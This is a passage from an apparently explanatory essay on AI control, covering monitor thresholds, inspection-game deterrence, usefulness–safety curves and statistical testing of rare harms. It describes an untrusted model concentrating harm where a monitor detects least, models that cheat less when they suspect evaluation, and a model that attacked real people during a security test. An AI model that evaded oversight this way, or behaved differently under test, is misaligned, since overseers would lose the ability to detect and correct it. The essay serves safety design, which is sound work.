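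The table applies this to 10,000 tasks, where one harm offsets 100 successes and one needless override offsets 0.3. The first rule flags 5% of harmless outputs in both groups. The second flags 30% in the weak group and 2% in the other, which is assumed to bring detection to 75% in both. The third gives every weak-group task to the trusted component.

| Rule | Needless overrides | Missed if harms are spread evenly | Missed if harms fall where detection is lowest | Total loss in the latter case |
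|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all tasks | 500 | 2 | 6.5 | 800 |
| A threshold for each group | 480 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 394 |
| Trusted component does the weak group | 1,450 | 1.35 | 1.5 | 585 |

Setting a separate threshold for each group halves the worst loss without adding needless overrides, but it lowers the average detection rate from 80% to 75%. Comparing the first two rules by that average would therefore lead a designer to choose the wrong one.

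The weak group is hard to find because the designer can only set thresholds for groups they have thought of, and the component might respond to a difference they haven't noticed. Dividing tasks more finely helps, but each group then needs its own harmful test examples. Showing a miss rate below 5% takes 59 examples for one group and 590 for ten.

With few test examples per group, the lowest measured detection rate tends to understate the monitor's true rate for that group. If the monitor detects 80% of harmful outputs in each of ten groups and the designer tests ten outputs per group, the lowest-scoring group will score about 60% on average. The designer should retest that group on fresh examples before giving up much usefulness to guard against missed detections there.

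### How often to check

Some checks, such as expert review, are too expensive to run on every task. Occasional checks can still protect the system if the chance of being checked deters the untrusted component from causing harm. Game theorists call this problem an inspection game and have studied it since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on verifying treaties.

Let g be what the component gains from a harmful output that nobody catches, d what it loses if caught, and q the probability of being caught. Behaving well earns nothing extra. A harmful output earns (1 − q) × g − q × d on average, so it doesn't pay if

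q ≥ g / (g + d)

If g is 1 and d is 9, the required rate is 10%. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for a state deciding whether to break a disarmament treaty.

The formula gives a rate of detection, which equals the rate of checking only if checks never miss. If a check detects 80% of harms, the designer must check 12.5% of tasks. If it detects only 35%, as in the weak group above, the designer must check 29%. The rate also has to be higher for tasks where the untrusted system gains more from causing harm, so a single rate for all tasks will be too low for some or higher than necessary for others.

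Penalising harmless outputs weakens deterrence because it makes good behaviour less rewarding. In Avenhaus's version with false alarms, the required detection rate rises to (g + f × α) / (g + d), where α is the chance that a harmless output triggers a penalty and f is the size of that penalty. If α is 5% and f is 5, the required rate rises from 10% to 12.5%.

### Committing to a random rule

A designer who decides each day whether to check can't maintain the required rate of checking. If the component always behaves well, checking seems wasteful, so the designer checks less. The component can then gain by causing harm, and the designer has to resume checking.

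Suppose each success is worth 1 point, each check loses 1 point, and each harm loses 100 points unless a check finds and prevents it. Checks then prevent at least as much loss as they cause only if at least 1% of outputs are harmful. The game therefore has an equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour, with 1% of outputs harmful and 10% checked. Over 10,000 tasks, the component attempts 100 harms and 90 get through. The total loss is 10,000 points, with 9,000 from the harms and 1,000 from the checks.

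If the designer instead commits in advance to checking slightly more than 10% of tasks, the component can't expect to gain from attempting harm. The checks still cost about 1,000, but a component that responds to the incentive attempts no harm. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) uses the term "leadership" for announcing a strategy and being bound by it. The designer could make the commitment binding by building the rate into the system so that nobody can lower it after a month without incidents.

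The commitment should specify how often tasks are checked, but not which ones. Checking every tenth task would also give a rate of 10%, but a component that learned the pattern would face no risk of a check on the other nine, so each task needs an independent chance of being checked.

"Slightly more" matters because at exactly 10% the component has no reason to prefer behaving well to misbehaving. Avenhaus's solution assumes that it behaves well in that case. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) instead assumes that people applying for benefits or loans will settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor. The auditor commits to a separate audit rate for each type of claim and uses small margins to control which false claims remain most attractive. In some cases no exact optimum exists, because the auditor can always do a little better by shrinking the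 margin but would do much worse by removing it.

Das and colleagues prove that a larger penalty can only help an auditor who commits. Agarwal and colleagues find a less reassuring result when a solver model and an auditor model both learn from rewards. In their equilibrium, doubling the gap between the solver's reward and its punishment halves the audit rate, for example from 10% to 5%, but doesn't change the share of bad answers, which depends only on the auditor's rewards.

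The two results differ because the second auditor can audit less when violations become rare. Agarwal and colleagues address this by adjusting both models' rewards during training, which reduced hallucinations in a small programming system by up to 52%. Holding the audit rate constant is a simpler remedy when the designer can set it directly.

Committing gives up some flexibility. Leshem and Tabbach's *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* compares it with letting the offender act first and then matching enforcement to the actual amount of non-compliance, in cases where enforcement can remedy the harm. Waiting to see how much harm occurs is a poor plan when nobody can undo it.

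### When being caught costs nothing

Deterrence depends on d, the machine's loss when someone catches it, and it isn't obvious what that loss would be. If d is zero, the required detection rate is 100%. If d stays at 9 but the gain from one harmful output is 1,000, the required rate is over 99%.

For a model in training, the loss from being caught can be the change that training makes to it. A caught failure leads to an update that makes similar failures less likely, so the designer can read the formula as a condition on the training signal, without assuming that the model fears being caught. Catching a failure no longer has this effect once the model is in use and not being updated.

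Being taken out of service is another possible loss. It could deter a component whose objective depends on future tasks, but not one that can fully achieve its objective in a single output. By definition, the designer doesn't know an untrusted component's objective, so they can't estimate g or d with much confidence.

It therefore seems unwise to rely on deterrence to prevent serious harm. The designer should have outputs checked before they take effect, so that catching a harm also prevents it. Random checks then protect only in proportion to their rate. If 10% of outputs are checked and the component isn't deterred, nine out of ten harmful attempts get through. When even one such harm is unacceptable, the designer has to check every output or leave the task to the trusted component.

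### Limiting what the component can condition on

A component can choose when to fail only by using information that distinguishes one task from another. If it couldn't tell which tasks were in the monitor's weak group, its harmful outputs would spread over both groups and the 80% average would apply again. Fudenberg and Liang develop this idea for a designer who doesn't know whether an AI's objective is the same as their own or the opposite.

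In one model, a treatment helps some patients and harms others. Each patient helped counts as 1, each patient harmed as −1, and each untreated patient as 0. For each group of patients, the designer knows what share would benefit but not which patients. The designer can treat everyone in the group, treat no one, or let an AI choose whom to treat, subject to two controls. The first fixes the number of patients treated. The second restricts the data the AI sees, so that each patient's chance of benefiting, given those data, lies between two limits.

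The designer calculates the payoff in the best case, where the AI is aligned and the data are as helpful as possible, and in the worst case, where a misaligned AI has the data that suit it best. They then weight the worst case by η and the best case by 1 − η. *Friend or Foe* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, suggests reading η as the probability that the AI is misaligned.

Suppose 400 of a group of 900 patients would benefit from treatment, and the designer puts a weight of η = 5/8 on the worst case. Treating nobody gives a payoff of 0. If the AI has full information and treats 400 patients, the best case is that all 400 are helped and the worst is that all 400 are harmed. The weighted payoff is 3/8 × 400 − 5/8 × 400 = −100, so the designer would do better without the AI.

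Now suppose the data can show that a patient is certain to benefit, but can never show that a patient's chance of benefiting is below one third. The designer lets the AI treat 150 patients. An aligned AI can at best help all 150. A misaligned one can at worst choose patients with a one-third chance, helping 50 and harming 100, for a net loss of 50. With a weight of 3/8 on the aligned case and 5/8 on the misaligned case, the payoff is 3/8 × 150 − 5/8 × 50 = 25, which is the best the designer can do with those weights.

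Three results follow from the model:

- Limiting the number of treatments isn't enough to make delegation a better bargain. With unrestricted data, every extra patient the AI could help in the best case adds one unit of possible loss in the worst case.
- The restriction on data should apply in one direction. If treatment is unlikely to help a group, the AI may see data that identify the patients who would clearly benefit, but the designer may need to withhold data that identify those it would clearly harm. If treatment is likely to help, the reverse applies.
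- The designer should delegate first in groups where about half the patients would benefit. The data can't put everyone's chance above the group's average, so a group with a 10% average allows only a weak lower limit.

Fudenberg and Liang illustrate the third result with three age groups, in which 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10 of patients would benefit. As η rises, the designer stops using the AI first for the 1/10 group, then for the 7/10 group and finally for the 4/9 group. With the model's payoffs, these changes happen at weights of about 56%, 71% and 90%, respectively.

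A designer of a switching rule can apply the same reasoning to each piece of information, asking how much it helps the component do the task and how much it would help the component choose where to fail. A program that drafts replies to customers needs the customer's question, but probably not their bank balance. For many tasks, though, the same information serves both purposes. The model also assumes that the designer knows how informative the data could be, which is hard to establish when the AI may find patterns nobody else has noticed.

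### Two older theories of delegation

Economists have studied delegation to a better-informed agent since at least Bengt Holmström's 1984 work. According to the summary in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024), the principal in these models usually knows what the agent wants but not what the agent has observed. The principal can't pay or fine the agent, only decide which actions to allow. A head office that knows its managers like to overspend might cap their budgets and otherwise leave them free to use what they know.

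Such a cap works because the head office knows which way the manager is biased. If the manager might want to spend either too much or too little, the head office would also need to set a minimum, leaving the manager less useful discretion. Fudenberg and Liang keep a limit on actions, through the treatment rate, but add a limit on information because they can't assume a particular bias.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) makes the more favourable assumption that a robot has the same goals as the human but is uncertain what they are. The robot can act, switch itself off, or let the human decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) sets the value of switching off at zero and assumes the human knows the value of the action.

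Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average. A rational human would allow the action only if it were good, so letting the human decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch working.

The result depends on the robot being unsure and the human being fairly reliable. If the human is wrong 20% of the time, deferring is worth 4, still more than acting. At 40%, the two are equal. A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 would lose 2 on average by deferring to a human who is wrong 20% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves in general that, with an imperfectly rational human, a robot won't leave its switch working unless it is uncertain.

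The off-switch game is a theory of how to build a capable component that would accept an override. It doesn't help a designer decide how far to trust an existing component, because it assumes the component aims to serve the human's interests. A switching rule for an untrusted component should work whether or not the component would defer.

### Calibrating on tests that a component may recognise

In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated on 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses these tests.

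An untrusted system's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't alone invalidate the test, but if that suspicion changes its behaviour, a threshold calibrated on tests will be wrong. In a small and tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to one test environment saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

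If a test understated the odds of harm by the same factor, about seven, the cost-based rule would require evidence about seven times as strong as it should. In the 10,000-task example, the required likelihood ratio should then be about 0.4 instead of 3, and the best setting would flag 20% of harmless outputs instead of 5%.

The threshold could also be too strict if the model behaves worse when it suspects a test. Such a model could cause real harm by mistaking real work for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in which a model tried to attack real people during a security test. In simulated recreations of the incident, the model frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated.

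So the designer needs to know how much behaviour changes, and in which direction. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 measures how often the model treats a situation as a test but gives little or no estimate of how this affects its behaviour.

Chen and colleagues model a misaligned system that can be deterred only by the prospect of not being deployed. If the system knows which tasks are tests, it behaves well in all of them and then does as it likes in real work, so the tests are worthless. If it can't tell tests from real work, and can't remember earlier tests, it has to behave well with the same probability in both.

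Suppose the system gains 9 from a harmful action in real use, loses 1 from a good one, and gets 0 if the designer never deploys it. The designer deploys it only if it behaves well in every test. With one test, the system's best strategy is to behave well 45% of the time, and the chance that it is deployed and causes harm is about 25%. With nine tests, its best strategy is to behave well 81% of the time. It then has a 15% chance of passing every test and, if deployed, a 19% chance of causing harm, so the chance that both happen is less than 3%.

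Tests are rarely indistinguishable from real work, but Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests can still screen out misaligned systems if the clues that distinguish them are imperfect and the designer commits to a rule for deployment. Designers can also rely less on tests by measuring false alarms in real use and estimating the base rate from a random sample of real outputs. To measure detection, they can give the monitor harmful outputs that the capable component didn't write, so that the monitor's scores don't depend on what that component suspects. Because these examples are constructed, they give at best a rough detection rate for each group.

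### The cost of caution if the component is benign

Many capable components may have no tendency to fail where checks are weak, and precautions against such a tendency then reduce usefulness without any benefit. In the example with 900 patients, a designer who gives the AI a 10% chance of being misaligned should expect a payoff of 0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 400 = 320 with unrestricted data. The cautious design would give 0.9 × 150 − 0.1 × 50 = 130. With the model's payoffs, restricting the data for this group is worthwhile only when η exceeds about 28%.

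Even those figures are for a misaligned AI that does as much damage as it can. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) argues that a designer should weigh a system's misalignment against its accuracy and the range of actions open to it. Delegating every decision would require almost perfect alignment, but delegating a particular kind of decision can be rational even if the system's values are noticeably wrong. A system that forecasts well but has slightly different priorities may still choose better than a perfectly loyal one that is ill-informed.

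Arms control officials have long objected in a similar way that analysts who use inspection games always assume a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is stable without working out what a state would gain from a violation. This is a good reason to analyse the worst case, but it doesn't justify every sacrifice made to prevent it.

The precautions in the table for the 10,000 tasks sacrifice very different numbers of successes. Compared with a single threshold, setting one for each group loses 44 successes if the harms are spread evenly and gains 406 if they all fall in the weakest group, so it is worthwhile if the designer thinks the second case has at least a 10% chance. Giving the whole weakest group to the trusted component loses about 220 in the first case and gains 215 in the second, so the chance would have to be just over 50%.

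## Drawing the usefulness–safety curve and choosing a point on it

Precautions like these are easier to compare on a graph that shows each rule, at each of its settings, as a point, with usefulness on one axis and missed failures on the other. This works for all four kinds of rule because each has an adjustable setting: the threshold on a suspicion score, the safety margin of a recoverability check, the α of a loss budget, or the trust parameter λ of a worst-case rule.

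To draw the curve, the designer should:

1. Fix the set of tasks, and define the harm before seeing any results.
2. Run the capable component alone on every task, somewhere its harmful outputs can do no damage, and run the trusted component alone on the same tasks. These results are the two ends of the curve.
3. Record the monitor's score for each of the capable component's outputs.
4. For each setting, work out which outputs the rule would override, and count the successes and missed failures that would result.
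5. Plot the points.

If the tasks don't affect one another, the designer can evaluate a new setting with arithmetic alone, using the results both components already produced for every task. For a drone, the designer has to repeat the whole flight at each setting, because an override changes what happens afterwards.

The table applies this to the earlier example of 10,000 tasks, in which the capable component causes 10 harms and each needless override loses 0.3 successes on average. Each percentage is the share of harmless outputs that the monitor flags. The last column compares each rule with the one above it.

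| Rule | Usefulness | Missed failures | Successes lost per extra harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable component alone | 0.90 | 10 | – |
| 1% setting | 0.897 | 5 | 6 |
| 5% setting | 0.885 | 2 | 40 |
| 20% setting | 0.84 | 0.5 | 300 |
| Trusted component alone | 0.60 | 0 | 4,800 |

### Dominated rules and mixtures

One rule dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A rule that ignores the monitor and tosses a coin to decide which component does each task has a usefulness of 0.75 and misses 5 failures. The 1% setting also misses 5 but has a usefulness of 0.897, and the 20% setting beats the coin toss on both measures, so the coin toss is never the best choice, however bad a harm is.

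The coin toss is still a helpful comparison because it shows what a designer could achieve without a monitor. To miss only 2 failures this way, the designer would have to give 80% of tasks to the trusted component, and usefulness would fall to 0.66. The 5% setting also misses 2 failures but keeps usefulness at 0.885.

Randomising between two good settings can be more useful than using the safer one alone. Suppose the designer wants at most one missed failure on average, and the 5% setting misses 2 while the 20% setting misses 0.5. If the system uses the 20% setting for a random two thirds of tasks and the 5% setting for the rest, it misses one on average. Its usefulness is 0.855, compared with 0.84 for the 20% setting alone. Provost and Fawcett prove in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that choosing between two settings with a weighted coin can reach any point on the straight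 line between them. If the monitor's scores are finely graded, an intermediate threshold will often do at least as well, so randomising helps most when there are only a few possible scores.

A mixture can also beat a rule that no single row of the table dominates. For example, suppose a rule has a usefulness of 0.86 and misses 1.5 failures. Using the 20% setting for a third of tasks and the 5% setting for the rest would also miss 1.5, but with a usefulness of 0.87. A designer should therefore compare each rule with the lines joining the best points, an outline called the convex hull. Provost and Fawcett show that a rule inside this outline is never the best choice, whatever the costs and the base rate.

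### Comparing curves that cross

Suppose a rival monitor has two thresholds. At the higher one, it flags 3% of harmless outputs and 50% of harmful ones, giving a usefulness of 0.891 and 5 missed failures. At the lower one, it flags 15% of harmless outputs and 97% of harmful ones, giving a usefulness of 0.855 and 0.3 missed failures. The original monitor is better if 5 missed failures are acceptable, but the rival's lower threshold dominates the original's 20% setting, so the two curves cross.

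Which monitor is better depends on how bad a harm is. If one harm is as bad as losing 100 successes, the original's 5% setting has a total loss of 350, against 480 for the rival's lower threshold. At 1,000 successes per harm, the rival's total loss is 750 and the original's is at least 1,100. Their total losses are equal at about 176 successes per harm.

The designer could also install both monitors, using the original at its 5% setting for half of the tasks and the rival at its lower threshold for the other half. This gives a usefulness of 0.87 with 1.15 missed failures. Either monitor alone could reach at most about 0.86 with that many missed failures.

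People often summarise a curve by the area under it, which would hide all of this. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026), a paper on training language models, warns that the area is meaningful only over a stated range that the curves share, and that it should not replace the table of individual settings. A designer who would never accept more than two missed failures has no reason to count how well a monitor performs at settings that miss five.

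### Exchange rates and floors

Even with a perfect curve, the designer must still choose a point on it. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) argues that software that returns the whole curve only defers this decision, and recommends fixing a target on one axis and optimising the other. The designer could instead set an exchange rate, which is the number of successes worth giving up to prevent one harm.

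Given an exchange rate, the designer moves down the table until the next step would lose more successes per harm prevented than the rate allows. This is the same as drawing parallel lines on the graph with the exchange rate as their slope and choosing the point where the best line that still reaches the curve touches it. Any rate between 40 and 300 leads to the 5% setting, so a rough estimate may be enough.

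The designer can instead set a safety floor, which caps missed failures, and maximise usefulness within that cap. With a cap of one, the best option is the mixture with a usefulness of 0.855. With a usefulness floor, the designer minimises missed failures. If usefulness must be at least 0.89, the best option is a mixture of the 1% and 5% settings, which misses about 3.3 failures.

Each floor implies an exchange rate between successes and missed failures. With the safety floor, a company gives up 300 successes to prevent the last missed failure. With the usefulness floor, it won't give up 40 successes to prevent one more. A company that applied the safety floor to one product and the usefulness floor to another could therefore do better on both measures. Allowing 0.1 more missed failures in the first product would gain 30 successes, and giving up 30 successes in the second would prevent 0.75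 missed failures.

A usefulness floor is the riskier of the two because it doesn't account for how many harmful outputs the untrusted system produces. If an upgrade raised that number from 10 to 100 and the monitor's detection rates stayed the same, a usefulness floor of 0.89 would still permit about the same mixture, but about 33 harmful outputs would now go undetected. It seems wise to combine a usefulness floor with a limit on missed failures, and to leave the work to the trusted component if no setting meets both.

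### How few harms a test can detect

The example assumes the designer knows the true rates. In practice, the designer has to estimate them, and missed failures are much harder to measure than usefulness because they are so rare.

If a system causes no harm in 3,000 independent trials, the designer can be 95% confident only that its rate of harm is below about 0.1%. A system with a rate of 0.1% would have a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. The 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. In the example, the capable component causes harm at a rate of 0.1% with no monitor, so 3,000 harmless trials are barely enough evidence that the monitor reduces harm.

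The 5% setting lets through harm on 0.02% of tasks. Showing that a rate is below 0.02% takes about 15,000 trials without a harm. A system whose true rate was 0.02% would cause three harms on average in that many trials, so it would pass only 5% of the time. A system has to be considerably safer than the limit to be likely to pass.

Smaller tests can be very weak evidence. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of producing no harmful output on a set of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used safety benchmark. Comparing two systems takes more trials. A tester needs about 3,700 trials of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The fall that the 1% setting achieves, from 0.1% to 0.05%, would take about ten times as many trials to detect.

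These figures assume independent trials, but testers often write many variations of one prompt. If each prompt has ten variations and the correlation between their results is 0.1, then by Kaur's correction 3,000 trials are equivalent to roughly 1,600 independent ones.

Testing the components separately doesn't avoid the problem if nobody knows how often they fail together. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a result showing that 1,500 failure-free trials on each of two components justify no tighter a limit on the system's failure rate than 3,000 failure-free trials on the whole system. Testing the monitor on outputs known to be harmful is more informative, because it measures how often the monitor fails when the capable component has failed. If the capable component can choose when to fail, the designer should plot the result for the kind of task where the monitor's detection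 rate is lowest.

### Choosing a setting and testing it on the same data

Suppose a designer compares ten monitors that each detect 80% of harmful outputs, and tests each on a different set of ten harmful examples. The chance that at least one monitor catches all ten of its examples is 68%. If the designer picks that monitor and reports its score, they will claim 100% detection for a monitor that misses a fifth of harmful outputs.

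The same thing happens when a designer tries many settings of one monitor. If each of 20 unsafe settings had a 5% chance of passing a safety test, and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Tests on the same data aren't independent, so the true figure would usually be lower, but the bias remains.

In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) measured how often this goes wrong. They studied models that return a score instead of text, for decisions such as whether to allow or block a message. The fallback was the cautious action, such as blocking. They capped the share of allowed messages that could be harmful at levels from 5% to 50%, and compared three ways of choosing a threshold across six datasets.

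The obvious method is to choose the threshold that allows the most harmless messages while meeting the limit on the calibration data. Thresholds chosen this way exceeded the limit on fresh data in 51.7% of cases. A threshold just inside the limit leaves almost no margin for chance variation between datasets. Treating the scores as probabilities exceeded the limit less often, in 42% of cases, but by much more on average. In the worst case, 78% of the allowed messages were harmful, against a limit of 5%.

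Their third method, from *Learn then Test* (2021), exceeded the limit in only 7.8% of cases. In the version they used, the designer lists the settings from most to least cautious before looking at the calibration data, then tests each in turn for strong evidence that its risk is within the limit, stopping at the first that fails. The chance of approving any unsafe setting stays below a chosen level, here 10%, however long the list is.

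However, the method often finds no acceptable threshold, and the system then has to use the fallback every time. With a 5% limit, it found one for only 10 of the 47 combinations of model and dataset, and with a 50% limit, for 36. With a 0.1% limit, it could not approve any setting without at least 2,302 allowed outputs in the calibration data, even if none was harmful. But the method is sometimes less cautious than trusting the scores. For one model, it raised the share of harmless messages allowed from 69% to 97% while staying within the 15% limit.

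A simpler precaution is to choose the setting on one set of data and test it on another. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) did this for a system that decides whether an AI agent should act, ask the user or refuse. It chose a threshold on development data and fixed it before running each final test once. The designer should also publish the results for every setting they tried, so readers can see whether the chosen one is an outlier.

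### Curves drawn from artificial failures

Failures that designers construct for tests can be much easier to catch than real ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight bug-finding programs for a total of over 80 years of computing time. The programs found many of the artificially inserted bugs but none of the 50 real ones known to be there. One likely reason is that most of the artificial bugs were in code the programs reached easily.

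The curve can also depend on how the test failures are made. De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, inserted faults into the same 20 functions of a cloud-computing service. Faults made by fixed rules caused one crash at start-up and seven silent failures, in which the service reported success but had done the job wrongly. Faults written by one language model caused six crashes and two silent failures. A monitor that mainly noticed crashes would look far better when tested on the faults written by the language model.

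The same problem occurs in medicine, where a review of 184 studies found that comparing clearly ill patients with clearly healthy ones overstated a test's performance about threefold (cited in Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*). Testing a monitor on ordinary outputs and ones written to be obviously harmful is a similar comparison. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found that monitors that read a language model's internal activity performed much worse when the text contained no explicit signs of the behaviour they were meant to detect.

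Artificial failures distort only the safety axis, because the designer can measure usefulness on real tasks. Suppose the 5% setting catches 80% of artificial failures but only 50% of real ones. Usefulness is still 0.885, but the system misses 5 failures instead of 2. Since usefulness matches what the designer expected, the mistake might go unnoticed until the failures caused harm. Drawing a separate curve for each source of failures would at least show how much the result depends on the source, and the designer could then choose a setting using the worst curve.

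### Moving along a curve and shifting it

Changing a threshold moves the system along its usefulness–safety curve, improving one measure and worsening the other. A better monitor or fallback shifts the curve itself. For example, if we ignore the extra resources it uses, the second check described earlier is as useful as the 1% setting but misses 1.45 harms instead of 5.

A shift can also change which setting is best. Suppose engineers improve the trusted component so that it succeeds on 75% of tasks instead of 60%. A needless override then loses 0.15 of a success, and moving from the 5% setting to the 20% setting loses 150 successes per harm prevented instead of 300. If one harm is as bad as losing 200 successes, the designer should now move to the 20% setting, because staying at 5% would miss part of the benefit of the improved component.

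Developers can also shift the curve by changing the capable component. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2025) trained language models to produce answers that a safety filter could judge more easily. The filter estimates the probability t that an answer is unsafe, and blocks the answer if t is above a threshold. Developers often train a model only to avoid being blocked, which can push its answers to just below the threshold. The filter makes the most mistakes near the threshold, with missed failures just below it and needless overrides just above it.

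Boundary Guidance gives each answer a helpfulness score, then adjusts it by t, the filter's score for how unsafe the answer is. It subtracts t if t is below 0.5 and adds t otherwise. This rewards the model for answers that are either clearly safe or clearly unsafe, and the filter will block the clearly unsafe ones.

They trained four models on 7,880 prompts, made up of 4,000 attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, 3,000 ordinary requests and 880 harmful questions. They then tested each model on 1,000 new prompts, with the filter in place before and after training. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harmfulness from 0 to 3.

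| Model | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell for all four models. Helpfulness rose for three, though the increase was statistically significant only for the smallest Qwen model and Gemma. Helpfulness fell for the largest model, but not significantly. Moderate risk control also improved performance slightly in Prinster and colleagues' experiments, so a safety measure doesn't always reduce usefulness.

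Two variations show how much the result depends on the reward. Without the helpfulness score, the three larger models did about as well, but the smallest began refusing almost everything and its helpfulness fell to 1.40. The other variation rewarded models for answering unsafe prompts in a more blatantly unsafe way, to make the answers easier for the filter to catch. The filter still missed some of these answers, so harmfulness rose for three of the four models, and helpfulness fell for all four.

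The method relies on the filter being more accurate when it is confident, and Ball and Haupt acknowledge that this may not be good enough when the stakes are very high. If the component is untrusted, training could also teach it where the filter is weak, because the reward for a low t is the same whether the answer is safe or merely fools the filter. GPT-4.1's ratings are some evidence that this did not happen here. After this kind of training, a designer should redraw the curve using a measure of harm that played no part in the training.

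### When developers' choices follow the curve

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes two ways to make an AI company's systems safer. Researchers can shift the curve by inventing techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or somebody can move the company along the curve by increasing its "safety budget", meaning how much usefulness it is willing to give up.

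The model describes a company's choices well if the company picks the measures that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost. Redwood gives two cases. In the first, a "rushed reasonable developer" shares the safety advocate's beliefs and values but can't slow down much, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. In the second, the developer cares less about the risk but will make concessions up to some limit, and the advocates choose which ones. Employees who threaten to resign might have this kind of influence, and they would naturally ask for the measures they think reduce risk most within that limit.

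The model works poorly when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The company then has a reason to choose whatever satisfies them with the least loss of usefulness. Suppose that moving from the 1% setting to the 5% setting would prevent three harms and lose 120 successes, while requiring human approval for one prominent type of request would prevent one harm and lose 300 successes. The threshold change is much better on the curve. But a regulator can easily check whether a person approves those requests and may be unable to check a threshold inside the company's software, so it might only be able to enforce the approval rule.

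In such cases, Redwood Research recommends judging a measure partly by its political feasibility, which includes how easy the measure is to explain and verify and who happens to support it. The loss of usefulness still matters, but it may not be the main obstacle. Redwood thinks these cases are plausibly more important than those in which a company makes a simple compromise.

A law that capped the total risk a company could impose would restore the incentive to choose efficient measures, since the company could meet the cap however it liked. Redwood doubts this will happen. It expects companies to impose risks so high that a government that believed the risk estimates would take much more drastic action, so a company that officially met such a cap would probably have done so with an inaccurate risk assessment. Because rare harms are difficult to measure, a regulator would find it hard to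 prove such an assessment wrong.
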